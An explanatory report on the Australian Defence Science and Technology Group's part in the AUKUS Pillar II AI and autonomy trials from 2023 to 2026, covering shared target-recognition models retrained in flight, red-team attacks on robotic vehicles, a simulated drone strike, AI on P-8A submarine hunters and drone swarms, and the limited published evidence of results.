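# DSTG's role in the AUKUS Pillar II artificial intelligence and autonomy trials

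## AUKUS Pillar II, DSTG and the stated aims of the AI work

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States established in September 2021. Pillar I is meant to give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is for jointly developing other advanced military technologies, and the Australian Department of Defence lists six areas: quantum technologies, artificial intelligence and autonomy, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, and hypersonic weapons and the means to counter them.

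Since April 2023, defence scientists from the three AUKUS countries have held a series of trials on autonomy and AI under a programme called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the Australian research body in the trials. The scientists have run AI models on one another's drones, and have attacked robotic ground vehicles with electronic warfare and lasers to find out what makes them fail. The programme's name varies slightly across official pages; the Australian Department of Defence (2024), for example, uses the singular "Technology".

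### DSTG and its mandate

DSTG is part of the Australian Department of Defence. Its task is to apply science and technology to protect Australia and its interests, according to the *Defence Science and Technology Group* entry in the Australian Government's official directory. Each division's chief reports directly to the Chief Defence Scientist, according to DSTG's *Our structure*. Professor Tanya Monro holds that post. The department answers to the Minister for Defence, Richard Marles, who is also Deputy Prime Minister.

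*Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024), the Australian Department of Defence's innovation strategy, describes DSTG's work more fully. It traces the group's history to 1908, and its modern form to 1974, when the government combined scattered research bodies into the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, DSTG's forerunner. DSTG does applied research, much of it sensitive or classified. Its scientists support military operations, advise on buying and maintaining equipment, and assess new technologies that could help or threaten Australia's forces. Others are largely responsible for bringing new equipment into service. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), a separate body within Defence, looks for promising inventions and a way to buy them, and the Navy, Army and Air Force are the users. A good result in a DSTG trial, including a RAAIT trial, therefore puts nothing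 into service unless another part of Defence takes it up.

The Australian Department of Defence lists eight divisions for DSTG, several of which are clearly relevant to the AI trials. Information Sciences covers autonomy and computing, and Platforms covers robotics. Sensors and Effectors covers research on sensing, electronic warfare and directed energy. Land and Integrated Force runs science programs for land forces. That division's chief, Shane Canney, spoke for DSTG about the 2023 South Australian trial in the department's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024).

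DSTG's role appears unchanged under the new innovation strategy that Defence issued in August 2026. Monro told reporters that the strategy was "an evolution, not a revolution", because the fundamentals of the previous one were right, and Admiral Mark Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, urged companies to start conversations with DSTG about the new priorities (Australian Department of Defence transcript, 2026). Neither the department's overview page, *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy*, nor its press release, *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), mentions DSTG or AUKUS by name.

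The 2024 priorities placed AI mainly under "trusted autonomy", a heading for systems that track and intercept targets while people supervise the decisions, whereas the 2026 priorities list autonomous systems and AI separately. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the strategy also calls for AI software to be certified and for the armed forces to be ready to adopt AI in command and control and in targeting. Monro described AI's role more narrowly. She said it is for decisions that people must make quickly with more information than they can process, and that it remains a tool in the hands of the expert.

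### Who runs the AI work

Working groups with members from all three governments have coordinated much of AUKUS Pillar II. In a briefing for the US Congress, *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, Nicastro (2024) counted at least eight groups, six for areas of technology and two for functional areas. The trials belong to the Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (AIA) Working Group. According to the article *AUKUS conducts trials for advanced AI-controlled robotic vehicles*, the US Department of Defense placed the 2023 vehicle trial under this group.

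Robert Hunjet was Australia's program lead in the group for the 2024 trial in the United States. The Australian Department of Defence gave his title but did not name his employer. His British counterpart was Commodore Rachel Singleton of the Royal Navy, head of the UK Defence AI Centre, the British military's hub for adopting AI. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, from August 2024, calls Singleton the UK lead for the working group. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, commented for the American side in several accounts of the trials. Those accounts identify her by that title, not as the group's US lead.

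DSTG is one of several organisations contributing to the science. Britain's main contributor is its counterpart, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Guy Powell was Dstl's technical authority for the 2023 vehicle trial, according to the UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. For the 2024 trial, the UK government listed DSTG among the participants, along with seven American organisations: the Air Force and Army research laboratories, two Army development centres (one for aviation and missiles, one for ground vehicles), a naval aviation centre and two Pentagon offices. Dstl also brought in five companies, including Deloitte and Cambridge Consultants.

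Officials outside DSTG are in charge of the policy. Hugh Jeffrey, who headed the defence department's strategy and policy group, spoke for Australia after the first trial. David Nockels, whose title covers defence trade, regulation and "AUKUS Advanced Capabilities", spoke for Australia on AUKUS Pillar II in a news story from the Australian Department of Defence (2026). His post is not in any of DSTG's divisions. DSTG seems to supply science to a programme whose direction is set by ministers and policy officials.

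### Target recognition, swarms and contested environments

Much of RAAIT depends on target recognition models, which are programs trained to mark possible military targets in images from cameras or other sensors. Typically, the model draws a box around each object and adds a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score.

To train such a model, people first label a large set of images, marking where each vehicle is and what kind it is. The model predicts the labels, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, which may be in the millions, to make its next predictions more accurate. Developers then test the model on labelled images held back from training, to check that it has not just memorised its examples. Its accuracy still depends heavily on those examples. A model trained only on images of tanks in desert sun may miss the same tanks under snow or camouflage netting, or mistake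 a tractor for a tank.

Correcting such errors means gathering new images and retraining the model, usually at a distant computing centre. In the AUKUS trials, scientists have tried retraining at the edge, meaning in the field, on or near the vehicle. They have also pooled their data, models and vehicles. Sablon told Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* that each nation used to build separate models from its own data for its own vehicles, whereas RAAIT allows any combination across the three countries. Pooling is appealing because three armed forces have seen more kinds of terrain and equipment than one, but it also means that a labelling mistake in one country's data can end up in a model on another country's aircraft.

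A recognition model is separate from the autonomy software, which plans the route and steers. RAAIT combines the two. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate by sharing information and dividing a task among themselves, so that one person can direct the group instead of piloting each machine.

Two military terms recur in the official accounts. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the work of finding out where an opponent is and what it is doing. A contested environment is one where the opponent interferes with that work by jamming radio links, falsifying or blocking satellite navigation, or blinding sensors. In the 2023 vehicle trial, for example, Australian scientists attacked the vehicles' electronics, optical sensors, and positioning and timing, according to the Australian Department of Defence. A drone that flies well on a quiet test range may be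 useless under such conditions because it loses its position or its contact with the operator. "Resilient" in RAAIT's name refers to the ability to keep working under these conditions.

### The stated aims

The most specific official account of RAAIT's purpose dates from December 2023, when the three defence ministers, Lloyd Austin, Richard Marles and Grant Shapps, met in California. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023) gives three purposes: force protection, precision targeting and ISR. Force protection means keeping one's own people and equipment from harm, for instance by spotting a threat early. Precision targeting means locating a target accurately enough to strike it without hitting its surroundings. The purposes overlap a good deal. A model that finds a missile launcher for a surveillance report has also produced most of the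 information needed to strike it, so whether the result serves ISR or targeting depends on how people use it.

The ministers also aimed to integrate RAAIT into national programs in 2024, with rapid adoption on land and at sea, but they did not name the programs. In the same statement, they did name an aircraft for submarine detection, saying the partners would deploy shared algorithms on the P-8A patrol plane. Later official wording of the 2024 target varied. In February 2024 the Australian Department of Defence reported that the ministers had announced the technologies "would be integrated", which is firmer than an aim, while the UK government wrote of an "intent to integrate". By August the UK government promised only that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven", and gave no year.

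Press releases about the trials often describe the purpose more softly. After the first trial, the Australian Department of Defence (2023) wrote of operating seamlessly with partners and of peace and prosperity in the Indo-Pacific, and Jeffrey spoke of learning how to field "robust and trustworthy AI" rapidly. The 2024 releases repeat that phrase with small changes, but they are not all mild. On 9 August 2024, the UK government opened its account of the American trial with drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The Australian Department of Defence began its account of the same event, published the same day, with algorithms "to support target detection and decision-making".

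The softer aims are consistent with the ministers' list but need different evidence. A trial can show interoperability fairly directly if one country's model runs on another country's drone and the data gets through. Assessing precision targeting requires figures on how many targets the model finds and misses, and how often it marks something harmless. Showing that a system is trustworthy requires further evidence, including an account of how it fails when conditions change. No field trial can show that shared AI makes the Indo-Pacific more stable, because that depends on how other governments respond.

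By 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards near-term use. The Australian Department of Defence now describes the mission of AUKUS Pillar II as faster development and delivery, with a particular focus on "near-term warfighting objectives". In December 2022, before any of the AI trials, the ministers had already endorsed efforts to speed up "near-term delivery" of technologies and approved demonstrations of autonomous systems for 2023 and 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministerial Joint Statement* (2022). The bluntness about fighting is new, and perhaps the impatience is too. Monro told a defence research summit in August 2026 that success would be measured by technology in operational use, not by partnerships, prototypes or plans, as the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported.

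Outside observers have made the same point. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Bryce Barros credits the partners with useful arrangements for cooperation and experiment, but argues that they should start from a shared military problem instead of a technology. He also argues that they should measure the time from an agreed need to first fielding, not the number of demonstrations. Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, attributed the difficulty to money and bureaucracy. He said that the countries had done most of the relevant work individually and had not invested enough together, Page (2026) reported in *Australia puts speed ahead of perfection in new defence technology strategy*. On both accounts, a series of successful RAAIT trials would not be enough to achieve the main aim.

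### The limits of the public record

The three governments have published little about this work. In the December 2023 statement, published by the Australian Department of Defence, the ministers said that many AUKUS advanced capability activities "remain classified" before listing projects. Earlier that year, *AUKUS Pillar Two*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had criticised the governments for releasing little beyond lists of topics and the names of working groups. More has been published since, but most of it is government releases quoting officials who run the programme or speak for it, and some of the press coverage repeats those releases closely.

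Such releases are good evidence that a trial took place, of who attended and of what the governments wanted from it, but much weaker evidence of how well the technology worked. Neither the British nor the Australian release of August 2024 gives the number of targets that the models found or missed, or describes the data behind the models. DSTG's share of the work is even harder to determine, because the releases often credit "Australia" or "Australian scientists" without naming an institution. Because so much of DSTG's research is classified, a gap in the published record cannot show that its scientists did no work in that area.

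## The 2023 trials: retraining models in flight and attacking robotic vehicles

The first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, southern England. Scientists there tested shared target recognition models on drones. In the second trial, TORVICE, held in South Australia that September and October, Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic vehicles to see how the attacks affected them.

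### The Upavon trial

Dstl organised the Upavon trial, and more than 70 military staff, civilian defence staff and contractors took part. The aim was to drive AI and autonomy rapidly "into responsible military use", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). A swarm of drones had to detect and track military vehicles in real time, but no government mentioned a real or simulated strike. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) called the task an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission, and the first under AUKUS Pillar II to put jointly developed AI on the partners' autonomous systems.

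Britain supplied Ghost drones from the company Blue Bear, and Australia supplied the CT220 drone from Boeing and its subsidiary Insitu. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle and a Viking robotic ground vehicle. Private contractors provided two older machines: an Abbot self-propelled gun, which the British Army retired in 1995, and an OT-90, a Czechoslovak version of a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle. The ministry did not specify which vehicles served as targets, but the two from contractors almost certainly did. An OT-90 would be a useful test because a model trained on Western armour may not have had any examples of one in its training data.

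The Australian participants were DSTG, the Australian Army and two suppliers. EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* names the suppliers as Boeing Defence Australia and Insitu Australia. Britain's contingent included Dstl, the Defence AI Centre, Blue Bear and the consultancy Frazer-Nash. The American participants were the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's ground vehicle centre and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the three national teams developed models together, tested them and flew them on one another's drones. The ministry did not say which organisation did what, so DSTG may have contributed algorithms, data, testing or all three. The clearest Australian contribution, the CT220, came from industry.

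### How a model learns a new target during a flight

The first of the two achievements that the governments advertised was the "live retraining of models in flight". None of the three governments has said where the computing took place at Upavon, but the models were probably retrained on the ground rather than aboard the aircraft. Several of the same organisations had worked that way in a similar British and American experiment on Salisbury Plain in late 2022. Scientists there retrained a model at a ground station and then updated the copy on a swarm of drones in the air, according to Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*.

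Suppose a Ghost drone flies over an OT-90 and its model doesn't detect the vehicle. The response would be to collect images, label them, retrain the model and update it in flight. These main steps follow Dstl's account of the 2022 system, and the details of the example are general machine-learning practice.

A missed vehicle sets off no alert, so an operator must first spot it in the video or learn of it from another source. The drone then sends its images to the ground station, where people draw a box around the vehicle in each one and label it "OT-90". Fifty frames from a single pass are much less useful than they seem, because they show the vehicle from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so the team would want images from several passes.

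Next, the training computer adjusts the existing model, which is far quicker than building a new one. It needs to mix old images with the new ones, because a model that trains only on OT-90s may get worse at finding Challengers, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, describes avoiding this effect as the core challenge in adding new kinds of target. The survey also warns of overfitting, in which a model relies on accidental details of its few examples. Such a model might learn to recognise the hedge behind the OT-90 instead of the vehicle.

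The team should then test the new version on images it kept out of training, including images of the old targets. If the results are good, the ground station sends the model to the drone by radio. A compact recognition model may take up only tens of megabytes, so the transfer need not take long. The drone replaces the old version and keeps searching. On its next pass, it should put a box around the OT-90.

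Dstl and its American partners took high-performance computers to the training area in California to retrain models at the edge during a US Army experiment in November 2022. At Upavon, the scientists retrained models to do better on known targets and to identify new ones, according to Forces News' *Aukus looks to drive AI into military capabilities* (2023). The governments did not publish how long retraining took in this trial. The figure of less than ten hours that Sablon gave Inside Unmanned Systems dates from 2024.

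Rapid retraining appeals to militaries because an opponent might defeat a fixed model for months just by putting netting over its tanks. A model is harder to fool for long if scientists can retrain it the same day, provided that they notice the problem and label the new images correctly.

### Running one country's model on another country's drone

The second achievement was model interchange. In the example, the British team passes the updated model to the Australian team, which loads it onto a CT220. The Australian drone can then find OT-90s even though no Australian has labelled one. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Australian defence official Hugh Jeffrey said the partners shared their updated models immediately.

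Copying the model file is easy, but the CT220's onboard computer must also be able to run it, and the drone's camera must produce images similar to those in the training data. If the CT220 flies twice as high as the Ghost with the same camera, the OT-90 appears half as long and covers a quarter as many pixels, so a model that works well on the Ghost may miss it.

The labels must also mean the same thing in each country. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which is unconnected with AUKUS, evaluated models trained on civilian images against a military dataset. The labels differed, so the researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single "vehicle" class. That made the comparison possible, but the output no longer distinguished tanks from buses. Armed forces that share targeting models need finer labels and need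 to agree on them before the mission.

British and US defence laboratories had signed a partnership agreement on AI and autonomy in December 2020. In October 2021 they demonstrated a shared platform with 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 datasets and five automated workflows for training and retraining, according to Ripple in *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*. The British contribution included "model cards", short descriptions of what a model does well and badly. These matter when models are shared because the borrowers did not see the training and may not know, for example, that a model's makers never tried it over snow.

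Australia was not part of that agreement, so DSTG seems to have joined work on a system whose main parts already existed, though it may have changed them substantially before the trial.

The British and Australian governments called both achievements "world firsts", and the British Ministry of Defence repeated this in an answer to a parliamentary question, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* claimed only "several firsts for the trilateral". The American wording is easier to defend, because the new part at Upavon was that three countries updated models in flight together. British and American scientists had updated a model in flight only months earlier, which Dstl described as a first for the UK. The US Air Force had also already updated target recognition algorithms on a U-2 spy plane in the air, according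 to The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo*.

### TORVICE

TORVICE is older than AUKUS. DSTG and TARDEC, an American army research centre, began it in 2015, and two DSTG representatives visited TARDEC in February 2016 to plan the project (Roddin, 2016, *Australia Defense Science and Technology Group Visits TARDEC*). Later that year, drivers in an office in Detroit steered modified Jeeps by satellite around Woomera, a test range in South Australia some 16,000 kilometres away. *An exciting new take on back seat driving* (2016), published by DST, as DSTG was then called, sets out a plan for three trials. The first was to show that remote control worked. In the second, in 2017, DSTG would try to defeat the vehicles with electronic warfare, and in the third, in 2019, it would test whether the resulting protections helped.

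The Woomera trial showed why such a vehicle needs some autonomy. Aliotta (2016) reported in *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* that the satellite link had a delay of about one second. Even delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds make remote driving much less effective. At 36 kilometres an hour, a Jeep travels ten metres in a second, so by the time a driver in Detroit sees a rock five metres ahead, the Jeep has already hit it.

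The AUKUS version added Britain. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area, a Dstl spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes (Savage 2024). Britain sent two Viking vehicles, a type also present at Upavon. The United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with autonomy software developed by the US Army. The vehicles were unarmed, but some stood in for robotic missile launchers on long-range strike missions, according to the Australian Department of Defence. They also practised supporting tasks, such as scouting a route.

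Australia's part was to attack the robotic vehicles. This is red teaming, in which a group plays the opponent to find weaknesses before a real opponent does. The attackers were probably mostly from DSTG, since the 2016 plan had already given it this role and one of its division chiefs commented on the trial. It is uncertain which chief, because the Australian Department of Defence attributed the comments to Shane Canney, while US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) attributed the same words to Peter Shoubridge. The comments are best read as DSTG's position that learning how the vehicles react "helps improve the system to overcome such attacks".

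### Why the attacks matter

The governments named three kinds of attack but gave no technical details, so the explanation here is mostly general.

An electronic attack can jam a vehicle's radio by drowning out its signals with noise. The vehicle then has to stop, turn back or carry on alone. A launcher that stops in the open is an easy target, but one that carries on cannot receive an order to cancel the strike. This is presumably why the scientists at Cultana measured both whether the vehicles completed their missions and whether they stayed connected to the network, since a vehicle could do one without the other.

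Navigation attacks exploit how faint satellite signals are by the time they reach the ground. If an opponent jams them, the vehicle can at least detect that it has lost its position. Spoofing is worse because the opponent sends false signals, and the vehicle may drive to the wrong place without detecting the error. A launcher uses its calculated position to aim, so an error in that position can also carry over to the strike. One defence is to compare the satellite position with data from the vehicle's own motion sensors. If the wheels have turned far enough for 50 metres but the satellite position has jumped by 500, the vehicle should treat the satellite position as unreliable. Motion sensors build up errors of their own, so they can replace satellite navigation only for a while.

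A laser can temporarily blind a camera, and a strong one can damage it permanently. It may also disturb lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. Aliotta reported that even without an attack, the sensors on the 2016 Jeep could not detect ditches and potholes from far enough away to stop. An attacker who blinds the camera at the right moment could make this weakness much worse.

The scientists wanted to find and fix such vulnerabilities. According to Savage, they were also looking for future technologies that could make the vehicles more reliable under attack. In 2016, TARDEC's director expected a solution to combine better hardware, such as antennas that resist jamming, with software that detects trouble and changes the mission. That software was still a research topic in 2025, when the Automotive Research Center's project *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous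 Ground Vehicles* began. The project, which involves the US Army, is about detecting and diagnosing attacks on a vehicle's sensors in real time and showing them to its operators.

### Two designs and few published results

Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) quotes a White House fact sheet that described the partners' early AI work as speeding up the adoption of autonomous systems and making them more resilient. The two trials closely match these goals. Upavon was a demonstration, so one successful flight was enough to show that shared AI could work. TORVICE was a search for failures, so an attack was equally useful whether or not it stopped a vehicle.

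The Upavon trial also tested different technology from TORVICE. It focused on recognising targets from the air, whereas the published accounts of TORVICE are about ground vehicles completing missions and staying connected. Success at Cultana would therefore be little evidence that the Upavon models can cope with decoys or camouflage. None of the governments has described retraining a model under attack. That would be a demanding test, because the drones need a radio link to send images down and receive the new model, and a jammer would target that link first.

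The three governments published no performance figures for either trial, and DSTG and Dstl staff appear to have published no technical papers on them. For Upavon, the most important missing numbers are the detection rate and the number of false alarms. Neither is much use alone. For example, a model that found 18 of 20 armoured vehicles would have a detection rate of 90%, but if it also marked 30 tractors, fewer than four in ten of its alerts would be correct. Judging the retraining would require both figures from before and after the update, for the old targets as well as the new one.

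For TORVICE, the UK government reported "a large number of missions" but not how many the vehicles completed. It would be useful to compare completion rates without interference and under each kind of attack. Bryce Barros's policy brief for ASPI proposes performance against agreed military requirements as the standard, which outsiders cannot apply without such numbers.

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a list of the attacks that worked would help an opponent, but that is a weaker reason for withholding every figure. The US Army disclosed the one-second delay and the trouble with ditches within months of the Woomera trial, and those details are more informative than anything the three governments have released about the vehicles' performance at Cultana.

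## The trials of 2024 to 2026: simulated strikes, submarine detection and drone swarms

At Upavon in 2023, the drones only had to find and track vehicles. In 2024 the three countries connected that work to a simulated attack. They then used the technology in larger exercises in Australia and Britain, where more of the users were soldiers. In a separate part of AUKUS Pillar II, they put AI on aircraft that hunt submarines.

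### The simulated strike at Project Convergence

The next RAAIT trial was part of Project Convergence Capstone 4, a US-led experiment with new military technology. The experiment took place in February and March 2024, according to Savage and Majumdar's *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. The trial was probably held at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California. Oliver's *AUKUS Pillar II milestones hint at future integrated autonomous, artificial intelligence operations* (2024) gives that location for a US military video about the trial. The governments announced the trial on 9 August, about five months after the experiment.

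According to Inside Unmanned Systems, a British RedKite drone searched for the opposing force using a plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application soldiers already used. The plug-in made adjustments during the flight based on incoming data. A second drone then took detailed images to confirm what the RedKite had found. The information went to the tactical operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided human oversight. An Australian XT-8 drone then carried out a simulated strike.

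The second drone takes closer images so that the team can catch false alarms. Suppose the RedKite marks 20 objects, of which 12 are military vehicles and eight are tractors or sheds. If the closer images let the team reject seven of the eight and keep all 12 vehicles, the share of correct alerts rises from 60% to 92%. The gain would be smaller if the same target recognition model judged both sets of images, because a model that mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle from far away may do so again close up. It is unclear whether a model or a person examined the closer images in the trial.

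The published description of the AI officer's job is also vague. It fits either an officer who studies the images and can refuse the strike or one who only checks that the software is running.

The Australian Department of Defence (2024) wrote that a team on the ground worked on AI models to detect targets "for simulated strike". The UK government's release opened with drones that help an operator to "disable and destroy" targets, and never mentioned that the strike was simulated. Both accounts can be true, since the British sentence describes the technology's purpose and the Australian one describes what happened, but someone who read only the British release could easily conclude that the drones had destroyed something. Fox News' *US, UK and Australia take next step in integrating AI defense systems* also omitted the word "simulated" from its sentence about the XT-8.

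The UK government also called the trial the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a "real-time military environment". That seems inconsistent with the Upavon trial, where drones had already tracked military vehicles in real time. The main new elements were the setting, a large exercise with around 500 soldiers from Britain alone, and the strike at the end.

### Under ten hours

Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon made the most specific claim about speed, telling Inside Unmanned Systems that the partners could collect data, train their AI, test it and adapt to unanticipated threats in less than ten hours at the edge. If that covers the whole cycle, a team that met an unfamiliar decoy in the evening could have a better model by morning. That would be useful in a campaign lasting weeks, but too slow to help a drone already over the decoy.

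Ten hours is also longer than many small drones can stay in the air. The cycle Sablon described may therefore involve more new data or more testing than the in-flight retraining the governments advertised in 2023. She did not say how the ten hours were divided between training and testing. Nine hours of training and one of testing would give much less reason for confidence than the reverse. Neither the British nor the Australian release repeats the ten-hour figure.

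Sablon also told the Australian Department of Defence that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI "based solely on US operational data". Access to images and experience they did not have was therefore probably an important benefit for the Americans of working with DSTG and Dstl.

The best clue to what DSTG did in the trial is the file name of a US military photograph in Breaking Defense's *AUKUS partners demonstrated ‘real-time’ AI tests at US Army’s Project Convergence*. The name contains the words "AUS DSTG UAV launch" and the number 240312, so DSTG staff seem to have launched a drone there on 12 March 2024. This fits with DSTG's place on the British list of participants and suggests that its scientists worked with the aircraft as well as the models. The file name does not show whether the drone was the XT-8.

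### Talisman Sabre 2025: a mock landing

Talisman Sabre is a large exercise that Australia and the United States lead every two years. In July 2025 the AUKUS partners used RAAIT technology there to "detect, disrupt and delay" a mock amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay, a training area in Queensland. According to the Australian Department of Defence, they used autonomous vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, and carried out ISR and simulated strike missions directed by a military headquarters.

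A landing poses problems that the earlier trials did not. A model trained to find armoured vehicles in fields must also recognise boats against glare and moving waves, and the system has to keep track of the force as it crosses the beach. Timing also matters more, because a drone that finds the landing craft when they are already unloading does little to delay the landing. The obvious way to judge the trial would be to compare how long the landing took with and without the drones, but the department published no such comparison. Its account of the landing also did not mention DSTG.

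### AI on the submarine hunters

At the same exercise, the Royal Australian Air Force flew AI on a P-8A Poseidon for the first time. The flight was part of the Undersea Warfare Stream of AUKUS Pillar II, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). It was not a RAAIT trial, although it used AI from all three countries.

The P-8A hunts submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and radio it to the aircraft. Operators often view the sound as a chart of frequency against time, on which a submarine's machinery may show up as faint, steady lines. Merchant ships, waves and whales add noise. With dozens of buoys in the water, a small crew cannot study every chart closely.

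The governments have not explained how their algorithms work, but in general such software can scan the signals from all the buoys at once and point the operator to the few that need attention. Captain Adam Allica, the project's Australian military lead, said that the models collect, analyse and classify undersea data so that crews can find and identify opponents faster than human operators could alone. Classifying a sound means judging what made it, such as a submarine or a fishing boat.

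DSTG's involvement is better documented here than in most of the RAAIT trials. The department named it as one of five Australian contributors, along with the Navy, the Air Force, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre and the group that buys and maintains equipment. A branch of the Navy led the development. The department did not say which part of the system DSTG's scientists built or tested.

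In December 2023, Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. The partners did more testing in March 2025 at Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. Michael Moore, who led the project for Australia, said they had tested new versions of the algorithms against each other. If two algorithms receive the same recordings and only one finds the submarine, the team learns which is better, even if conditions that day were unusually easy or hard.

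Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the responsible AI lead at an Air Force innovation unit, called the AI "a helper, not a decider". That description is plausible for a system that sorts sounds for a crew. A false alarm would typically waste some of the crew's time and perhaps a few more buoys. Missing a submarine is more serious, particularly if operators rely on the software and stop checking signals it ranks low.

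### Six drones over Salisbury Plain

In March 2026, British, American and Australian troops tested drone swarms at the Army Warfighting Experiment, an annual British event. The three-week experiment took place near Copehill Down on Salisbury Plain. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the first two weeks were for preparation and planning, and in the third the three nations took turns flying missions.

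Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that his team used "pretty simple AI software". An operator assigned an area and a type of mission. The drones flew there, divided the area among themselves, scanned it and sent images back to the operator's device. The team launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises that the department did not name.

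Going from two drones to six could in principle cut the time needed to search an area by two thirds, but the difficulty of coordinating them grows faster than the number of drones. Any two drones might collide or search the same ground twice, and the number of pairs rises from one to 15. Six drones also send back three times as many images, so the operator needs better target recognition to keep up.

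DSTG engineers embedded with the troops worked with them to evaluate how the swarms behaved, improve target recognition and help the partners' systems combine their sensor data. This is the clearest public description of DSTG's practical work in any of the AI trials. The engineers were helping users make the system work, whereas DSTG scientists seem to have acted as a red team in South Australia in 2023.

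The teams improved the models through repeated cycles of identification and confirmation. Most likely, a model marked a possible target, a person judged whether it was right, and the team used that judgement in the next round of training. This gives the model examples from the woods and weather in which it has to work, including near-continuous rain on Salisbury Plain. But the person checks only what the model has marked, so confirmation doesn't correct for vehicles it has missed. Trial organisers can identify those vehicles because they know where they parked them, but soldiers in a war usually cannot.

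Labelling is still slow. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards told the British Army that putting in a significant number of images of battlefield objects was "a mammoth task".

A shared command hub let the three countries exchange mission data almost immediately. Data from a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it on to the American and Australian servers, so the partners could receive it without operating the drones that gathered it. The teams also had to agree in advance on rules for what a swarm may do. The British Army, which did not publish the rules, compared this to giving orders to a soldier and described reaching agreement among three countries as a key part of the experiment.

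It is uncertain whether the experiment counts as a RAAIT trial. The British and Australian accounts describe it as AUKUS work but never mention RAAIT. The Australian Department of Defence's overview of its Pillar II activities lists it under AI and autonomy, directly after the Shoalwater Bay trial. Its technical content is very similar to RAAIT's. Hing-Wah Kwok of DSTG said that retraining models in the field and rapidly exchanging them with partners through common standards was "a real force multiplier", and the governments had advertised the same two abilities at Upavon. The experiment is probably best treated as a continuation of RAAIT's work, whether or not it was formally part of the programme.

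### Maritime Big Play

The partners also test uncrewed vehicles at sea in a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play. In October 2024, operators in Australia and the United States controlled each other's vehicles from across the Pacific. *AUKUS partners make waves acoustic communication testing* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) reports that at Talisman Sabre in 2025, Australians at Jervis Bay handed control of a very large British underwater vehicle, which was in the UK, back to its British operators. A larger exercise in late 2025 involved more than 200 people and about 30 technologies, including an Australian one-way attack drone that struck a target (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The department mentioned scientists at that exercise but not DSTG. *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2026) does name DSTG, as one of the organisations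 developing payloads for uncrewed vessels, some of which were to take part in the October 2026 exercise in San Diego.

### Did RAAIT reach the armed forces?

The ministers had aimed to integrate RAAIT into national programs in 2024, but no public document shows that they did. That August, Inside Unmanned Systems still described the benefits as coming "once matured and integrated into national platforms". After the Shoalwater Bay trial, the Australian Department of Defence wrote of the technology's potential in future operations. The United States Studies Centre's January policy brief, *Impact and effort* (2026), still classed RAAIT as a set of experiments. It proposed that the partners move on to fielding large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, with a plan for buying them.

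The closest thing to adoption is the map plug-in from Capstone 4, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory planned to release more widely. Soldiers already had the underlying application, so they could have used the plug-in without anyone buying a new drone. It is unclear whether that happened.

Some integration may be classified, but the governments have been quick to publicise world firsts and would probably have announced meeting a target they had set in public. By comparison, the ministers promised shared algorithms for the P-8A in the same December 2023 statement, and 19 months later the department reported a flight. That was a first flight at an exercise, still some way short of routine use on patrol.

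Colonel Jake Penley, who directs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, said after the Salisbury Plain experiment that autonomous systems "are no longer experimental". That is a fair description of modern warfare, given how armies use drones in Ukraine, but it is less convincing for the AUKUS swarms. Lance Corporal Smith's main conclusion from the same event was that the systems needed more work, and the British Army is planning a bigger experiment for 2027 mixing real and virtual drones.

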